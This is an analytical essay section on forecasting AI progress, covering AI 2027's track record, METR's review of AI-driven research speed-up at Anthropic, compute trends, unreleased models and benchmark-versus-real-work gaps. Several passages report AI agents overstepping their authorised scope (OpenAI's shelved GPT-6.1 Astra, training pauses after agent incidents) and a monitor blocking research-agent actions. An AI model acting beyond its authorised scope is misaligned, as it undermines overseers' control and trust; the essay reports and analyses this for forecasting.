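The measured accuracy of a forecast also depends on the starting score. *AI 2027* predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it rose to only 74.5%, 19% of the predicted gain. A comment on tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, puts the best score when *AI 2027* was published at about 64%. From that starting score, the actual gain was about half of what was needed to reach 85%.

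The project graded progress on METR's 80% time horizon at 1.04 times the pace of a central trajectory from its model, but at 0.66 times the pace of the curve it originally published, which contained an error. On the central trajectory, the horizon reaches about three working weeks by the end of 2026. To get there from Mythos Preview's 3.1 hours in May, the horizon would have to double about every six and a half weeks.

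By November 2026, the same forecasters thought actual progress was ahead of the scenario on a different measure. On 5 November, METR reported on an 11-week investigation of AI research at Anthropic. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development* reports that Anthropic's own version of the ECI has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before (95% range 1.5 to 2.8). METR attributes most of the acceleration to AI.

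Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI alone now speeds up progress at Anthropic by a factor of 1.7, which is five months ahead of *AI 2027*. In the forecasts that accompanied *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model gave this a probability below 4%. The miss is serious if the factor is right, but METR would not be surprised by a total speed-up of between 1.3 and 3 times.

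METR's figure also includes models that Anthropic has not released. Zvi acknowledges in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the public models alone could support a different account, in which progress jumped once, at Mythos, and otherwise kept the same pace. The difference is smaller on OpenAI's internal version of the index, which has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, compared with 14 for Epoch AI's, according to the Russian article *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). A forecast from the trend can therefore be accurate for the public frontier but underestimate what developers have in-house.

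### How few independent tests there are

These forecasts cover different measures, but nearly all of them concern the same developers and the same two years. If reasoning models had improved more slowly in 2025, scores on SWE-bench Verified, Cybench, RE-Bench and METR's tasks would probably all have been lower. Forecasters who extended the older trends would then have looked more accurate on every measure, and *AI 2027* would have looked less accurate.

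If n forecast errors all have a correlation of ρ with one another, their average is about as informative as

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent errors. With eight forecasts and a correlation of 0.5, that is 1.8. The true correlation is unknown, but it would have to be very low for the cases above to count as more than a handful.

Adding start dates helps less than it seems to, because two one-year forecasts that start a quarter apart share nine months of outcomes. The backtest of ECI scores at the start of this section avoids this overlap by forecasting only one quarter ahead, but all four of its forecasts fall within a single period of steady growth. The September 2024 test is the only one here that covers a change in the pace of growth, and it has the largest error.

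For the same reason, a good coverage record is weak evidence. A method whose 90% ranges are accurate would capture five out of five independent outcomes 59% of the time, while one whose 90% ranges actually cover only 70% of outcomes would do so 17% of the time. Five successes out of five favour the accurate method by only 3.5 to 1, and by less if the outcomes are correlated.

Other technologies provide more cases, such as the 53 in Farmer and Lafond's study, the seven fighter aircraft and the exascale computer. These cases are more independent of one another, but none of the technologies improved as fast as AI has. Zhang and colleagues' compute-based boundaries were tested on thousands of models, but only from one quarter to the next. For AI forecasts a year or more ahead, the most useful new evidence would come from another change in the pace of progress, provided forecasters have recorded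 their methods and ranges beforehand.

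## Why an extrapolated frontier can mislead

An extrapolation can fail even when the scores are accurate and the curve fits them well. Developers may be unable to keep increasing the compute and money that produced past gains, or AI may speed up its own development. The public record may also miss the best existing models, leave out an attribute that users need, or rely on tests that differ from real work. Saturated benchmarks, faulty questions and changes of harness also distort the scores themselves.

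### Slower growth in inputs

A trend line fitted to dates has no term for compute, money or staff. If these inputs grew steadily in the past, the slope includes their effect, and extending the line assumes they will keep growing at the same rate. According to Globaia, a site that charts AI data, training compute for frontier models has grown more than 10,000-fold since 2020, or by a factor of about 4.6 a year over six years.

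Suppose half of the ECI's 14 points a year comes from compute that grows fourfold annually, and that each doubling of compute adds the same number of points. If compute growth slows to one doubling a year, it contributes 3.5 points instead of 7. The frontier then rises by 10.5 points a year, and a 14-point gain takes 16 months instead of 12.

Epoch AI notes that developers began using more compute to run models, did more reinforcement learning and introduced reasoning models over the same few months, so we can't tell from benchmark results how much each change contributed to progress. This matters for forecasts because the three could reach their limits at different times.

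If compute for reinforcement learning grows tenfold a year while the total training budget grows fourfold, reinforcement learning's share of the budget rises 2.5 times a year. Starting from 1%, that share would reach 39% after four years and nearly 100% after five. It would reach 100% in about two and a half years if it started from 10%. An analyst who doesn't know the current share therefore can't say when this source of growth will slow.

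The scores alone give little warning of a slowdown. The table shows three hypothetical time horizons that start at one hour and initially double every four months. The first grows exponentially, and the other two follow logistic curves with different ceilings.

| Months | No ceiling | Ceiling of 1,000 hours | Ceiling of 100 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 4 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
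| 8 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 3.9 |
| 12 | 8.0 | 7.9 | 7.5 |
| 24 | 64 | 60 | 39 |
| 36 | 512 | 339 | 84 |

After one year, the lowest curve is only 7% below the exponential. METR's 95% range for Claude Opus 4.5 ran from about half the central estimate to 2.3 times it, so a single measurement with that much uncertainty could not reliably distinguish the curves even after two years. After three years, the highest forecast is six times the lowest.

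If the horizon follows a logistic curve, its growth rate falls in proportion to the share of the ceiling it has reached. A doubling time that starts at 4 months is still only 4.4 months when the horizon is at a tenth of the ceiling. When the doubling time reaches 6 months, the horizon is at a third of the ceiling and can't double twice more.

A cut in spending usually takes time to affect new models, so it is better to watch the inputs. Revenue is one early indicator because it helps pay for compute. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, finds that the combined revenue of frontier AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annualised rate of eightfold in early 2026. OpenAI's revenue had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's tenfold.

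The growth rate of a total like this can rise even if no company's does. Suppose one company has revenue of 9 and grows 3.5-fold a year, while another has revenue of 1 and grows tenfold. Their total grows 4.2-fold in the first year, 5.1-fold in the second and 6.6-fold in the third, because the faster-growing company makes up more of it each year. Todd therefore asks whether Anthropic can keep up its pace once it earns most of the revenue. Similarly, the best score on a frontier starts rising faster when a fast-improving developer overtakes a slower one, even if each improves at a constant rate.

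The revenue figures show no sign of an imminent slowdown, but they don't support a forecast for many years ahead. An analyst can show how a forecast depends on compute growth by publishing separate versions for continued, slower and flat growth, and stating which one recent data support.

### AI that speeds up AI research

An extrapolation would be too low if better AI sped up AI research, which would then produce still better AI. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), by Tom Cunningham, Parker Whitfill and seven other economists, studies simple models of this loop. According to Cunningham and Whitfill's summary for METR (2026), the result depends on how strongly a gain in capability speeds up the next one. The least certain part of the loop is how much algorithmic progress speeds up as AI models improve.

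An acceleration could end if developers run short of data, compute or experiments, or if AI systems become better at AI research without becoming better at much else. Cunningham and Whitfill find none of these reasons overwhelming and cannot rule out a long, rapid acceleration. They describe their estimates of the feedback's strength as very loose, so their models help identify what to measure but provide little basis for forecasting dates.

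Even strong feedback need not lead to infinite capability at a finite date. Ord points out that this would require the time taken by each round of the feedback loop to shrink rapidly towards zero. If developers always need at least two months to build and test a new generation of models, they can complete at most six rounds a year, though growth could still be faster than exponential.

The most direct evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the 11-week investigation that found progress at Anthropic was about twice as fast as before. For the benchmark part of this finding, Globaia reports that Anthropic's models gained about 15 points a year on the company's internal version of the ECI before October 2025, and about 29 points a year since.

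*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR's estimates of the speed-up range from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and that including other developers' models gives 1.4 times. A company that is catching up improves faster than the frontier does. For example, if it starts a year five points behind and finishes level while the frontier rises by 15 points, it gains 20 points and appears to be improving a third faster than the frontier.

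According to Globaia, METR considers the lower figure closer to the truth if Anthropic was behind the frontier in 2025, but too low if other companies' earlier models were better tuned to these benchmarks.

METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current speed-up to AI, and is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. The compute that researchers use to test ideas is a separate input. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that Anthropic would have had a strong incentive to expand it as AI made its researchers more productive. He uses a formula from Ryan Greenblatt:

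software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

If labour and research compute grow by the same factor, labour accounts for 55% of the increase on a logarithmic scale. METR attributes 80% of the speed-up to AI, so AI labour would account for 44% of the whole, which agrees with Tadepalli's estimate of less than half. This division is partly a matter of definition, because AI's usefulness may be the reason for the extra compute. It still matters for forecasts, because better AI researchers might not sustain the faster pace if research compute stopped growing.

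Staff surveys suggest a much larger effect. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic employees who used its most capable internal model estimated that they were, on average, about 12 times as productive as without AI. If that were true of all research labour and compute stayed the same, the formula would give a speed-up of 3.9 times, almost double METR's estimate. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic survey and found the results weak evidence about overall risk, because of the small sample, the wording and the difficulty of getting calibrated answers. The AI Futures Project cites estimates of 1.04 to 1.2 times from a METR study and an average of 4 times from Anthropic's April 2026 survey. METR thought the estimates in its own study were too low because of who took part.

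Anthropic also tracks how much of its research AI does. It divided the work of making its models into 378 kinds of task and rated AI's role in each from 0 to 5. At the "leads" level, Claude does most of a task from a high-level request and a person approves the result. Globaia reports that Claude led 1% of the work in March 2026, then 3%, 12%, 14%, 22% and 26% in the following months. No part of the work was fully automated.

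Claude's ratings matched staff ratings exactly 59% of the time, while two staff members rating the same task agreed only 35% of the time. This suggests that the ratings are usable, but forecasts from them depend heavily on the curve fitted. A straight line through the six shares reaches 90% in August 2027, while one through their log-odds reaches it in December 2026. The second line fits the latest data poorly, giving 35% for August. Todd, whom Zvi quotes, expects Claude to be leading Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and thinks nearly full automation by the end of that year is plausible.

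A rising share of tasks led by AI does not translate directly into faster progress. If the tasks Claude led had taken 26% of research time and then took none, research would be only 1 / 0.74, or 1.35, times as fast. The remaining gains would have to come from tasks that people and AI do together. Epoch AI's map of research work, which Globaia reproduces, shows AI leading in writing code and launching training runs but only assisting people who choose projects or allocate compute. Those decisions could become the bottleneck.

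In its public risk report in August, Anthropic described the overall speed-up as "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version had a central estimate just below 2, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version. The two organisations therefore disagreed less about the number than about how to describe it. METR still concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring" (quoted in KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*).

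The description matters because companies base safety decisions on such levels. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

Outsiders can check little of this. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and METR notes that much of it had several plausible interpretations. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He defends them in a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying the details are commercially sensitive and could help others go faster.

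**A jump or a loop.** The data so far are compatible with a single jump to a faster pace and with a loop in which the pace keeps rising. The two look similar at first. Suppose progress is now at 28 points a year and either stays there or doubles every year:

| Months from now | Gain at a constant pace | Gain if the pace doubles yearly | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7.0 | 7.6 | 0.6 |
| 6 | 14.0 | 16.7 | 2.7 |
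| 12 | 28.0 | 40.4 | 12.4 |

An analyst would need at least half a year of data to distinguish a constant pace from the AI Futures Project's model of the loop, because a new AI system's score has an error of about 2 points. By then, the two forecasts for the following year would be far apart. Globaia reports that a constant pace would bring two years' worth of earlier progress in 2027, while the AI Futures Project's model gives four to five years' worth.

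METR saw no significant bottleneck that would stop progress within 12 months, though its view of the bottlenecks changed several times during the investigation. In an analysis that Globaia summarises, Ben Norman, Joshua Landes and Harry Waterman suggest that one larger training run could explain the jump. If the real speed-up is only 1.2 to 1.5 times, they expect superintelligence around 2030 instead of 2027.

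AI has probably sped up research at Anthropic, but the evidence for a self-reinforcing loop is much weaker. An analyst should publish one forecast with the loop and one without it, and give each a probability. If progress kept accelerating after research compute stopped growing faster, that would be evidence for the loop.

### Models that the public record misses

Developers finish models before they release them, so the public frontier follows the internal one with a delay. A constant delay lowers the public curve without changing its slope. If the delay changes, the slopes differ:

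public slope = internal slope × (1 − yearly change in the delay)

Suppose the internal frontier rises by 20 points a year. If the delay before public release grows from two months to five over one year, the public frontier gains 20 × (1 − 0.25), or 15 points. If the delay returns to two months over the next year, the public frontier gains 25 points. An outside analyst would see progress speed up by two thirds, even though the developers' pace had not changed.

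METR's report on Anthropic describes three unreleased models. According to The Indian Express, the first finished training in July 2026, the second in August or September, and the third in September or October. The first was therefore still unreleased more than three months after its training ended. Anthropic may have needed that time for safety tests, but its staff were already using internal models to develop the next ones.

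Globaia now puts the ECI frontier at 174, which Claude Fable 5.2 scored in November. That is about 5 points above the level we get by extending the earlier trend from GPT-6 Astra, or about four months of progress at 14 points a year. Starting from 174, the frontier would reach 180 in April 2027 at the same pace, while extrapolating from Astra's score gives a range of July to September.

Part of this jump may come from a revision of the index. GPT-4 scores 122 in Globaia's figures, about 4 points lower than in Epoch AI's September table, although Claude 3.5 Sonnet is still fixed at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. A revision that stretches the scale below 130 may also stretch it above 150. Even if the jump remains after the whole series is refit, it could come from the release of a backlog of internal gains.

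Restricted access has a similar effect. Axios reported in September 2026 that OpenAI gave only a small group of testers access to the full cybersecurity capabilities of GPT-6 Astra. When outsiders run a hacking benchmark on a version with safeguards, they partly measure its refusals, so a flat public curve might mean that companies have strengthened their safeguards.

The training pauses of 2026 are hard to detect in the scores. In August, OpenAI announced that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on models it planned to deploy. At 14 points a year, two weeks of lost progress is about half a point, a quarter of the typical error in a new model's score. The Associated Press reported that OpenAI paused training of its latest models in late September after further incidents with its agents. If such a pause lasted three months and stopped all progress, the frontier would be 3.5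 points lower than it would otherwise have been. A pause at one company may not slow the frontier if a competitor holds the record.

Analysts should therefore record announced pauses and release restrictions alongside the scores, and say whether a forecast concerns public or internal models. Outside evaluators can help forecasters compare the two. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes an assessment in which METR had access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. If evaluators published the date and score of each such model, even under a codename, forecasters could estimate the release delay instead of guessing it. If that delay changed suddenly, they would have reason to distrust the trend in public models' scores.

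### Attributes missing from the axes

A system can look advanced because its designers gave up something that the analyst did not measure. For example, the F-5E in the fighter-jet study had a range of only 120 miles, the shortest of any aircraft that Inman and colleagues examined, but the model did not include range.

Martino had 17 attributes to choose from but could use only four in the regression, because there were so few aircraft and the attributes were so closely related. The important attributes can also change. Inman and colleagues note that a model for fighters after 1982 would probably need a measure of stealth, although military secrecy could make the data hard to collect. An analyst who kept the old attributes would have missed much of what designers were then trying to improve.

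GPT-6.1 Astra shows how the same problem can arise with AI. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported in September 2026 that OpenAI had shelved the model's planned October release because it did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. The ECI does not measure this, so even a record score would not have shown that OpenAI considered the model unfit for release.

Such an attribute can also distort the measured pace. Suppose a developer can gain 2 ECI points by accepting a model that oversteps its instructions twice as often. At 14 points a year, that gain counts as seven weeks of progress, whether or not users consider the new model better. The time horizon has a similar problem because it combines a model's ability to finish a task with its willingness to follow the task's rules, as METR's three estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol showed.

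Longer tasks make reliability more important. Globaia reports that a live monitor at Anthropic blocked about 1 in 47,000 actions by the company's research agents in August 2026. If every action had the same independent chance of being blocked, about 2% of tasks with 1,000 actions would contain a blocked action, as would about 19% of tasks with 10,000. A model with a longer time horizon could therefore cause more trouble per task even if its error rate per action stayed the same.

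Blocked actions are an imperfect measure of reliability, because a stricter monitor blocks more actions and some blocks are false alarms. To compare models, a tester would need to run them on the same tasks with the same monitor. The analyst could then set a minimum standard of reliability and draw the frontier only through models that meet it. This avoids adding another axis, which matters when there are few models.

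A minimum standard helps only with attributes that someone has thought to measure. If a developer withholds a model with leading scores, or users avoid it, the data may be missing an important attribute. The analyst should find out why before adding the model to the curve, but should keep it in the data as evidence of that possible gap.

### Benchmark scores and real work

High scores do not guarantee that a model is useful at work. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* notes that by 2018, language models had exceeded human performance on a test of reading comprehension but were still useless for most tasks.

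Automatic grading can produce the same gap in programming. When METR (2025) ran an agent on a small set of real software tasks, its code often passed all the tests but very rarely passed manual review. Suppose an agent passes the tests on 60% of tasks and reviewers accept a third of those solutions, so it produces usable code for 20% of tasks. If a later agent passes the tests on 90% but reviewers accept only a quarter of its passing solutions, the benchmark score rises by 30 points while the usable share rises by only 2.5 points, to 22.5%.

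Even usable work may have a limited effect if other steps take just as long as before. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, with no corresponding rise in downloads, according to an article that MIT Sloan published in September 2026, *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*. A simple model can reconcile the first two numbers. If coding takes a share s of the time needed for a release and becomes 2.8 times as fast, releases become

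1 / (1 − s + s / 2.8)

times as frequent. This equals 1.3 when s is about 36%. Even instantaneous coding would then increase releases by only 56%, because design, testing, review and other work would still take 64% of the original time.

This calculation uses the largest reported increase in activity and treats activity as a measure of speed, although developers may discard some of the extra code. Downloads are a less direct measure of AI's abilities than releases because they depend on demand. If people have a fixed amount of time for new software, better tools for developers may not increase total downloads. The study is good evidence against converting coding output directly into economic output, but it doesn't show that models have stopped improving at coding.

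The evidence about ability itself is mixed on OpenAI's research tasks, where the 50% time horizon has grown much faster than the 80% horizon that Naam emphasises. A researcher who can check results and retry failures may have benefited a lot, while someone who needs an agent to succeed four times out of five may have noticed little change.

The gap may also narrow as people reorganise their work around better tools, so a conversion from scores to output that held in 2025 may not hold in 2027. Globaia cites a Stanford finding that companies' use of AI agents is still below 10% in most business functions, while scores on four agent benchmarks have reached 66% to 93%. Low use can reflect cost, regulation or slow purchasing as well as weak performance.

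Where possible, it is best to forecast an outcome from its own history. Someone who wants to predict software releases should collect data on past releases, test whether adding benchmark scores improves the prediction, and use the scores only if it does. Where no such history exists, a sample of real tasks with human review is a better starting point than another automatically graded test. If scores rise while the share of work passing review stays flat, that is a clear warning that the benchmark trend no longer describes what users get.
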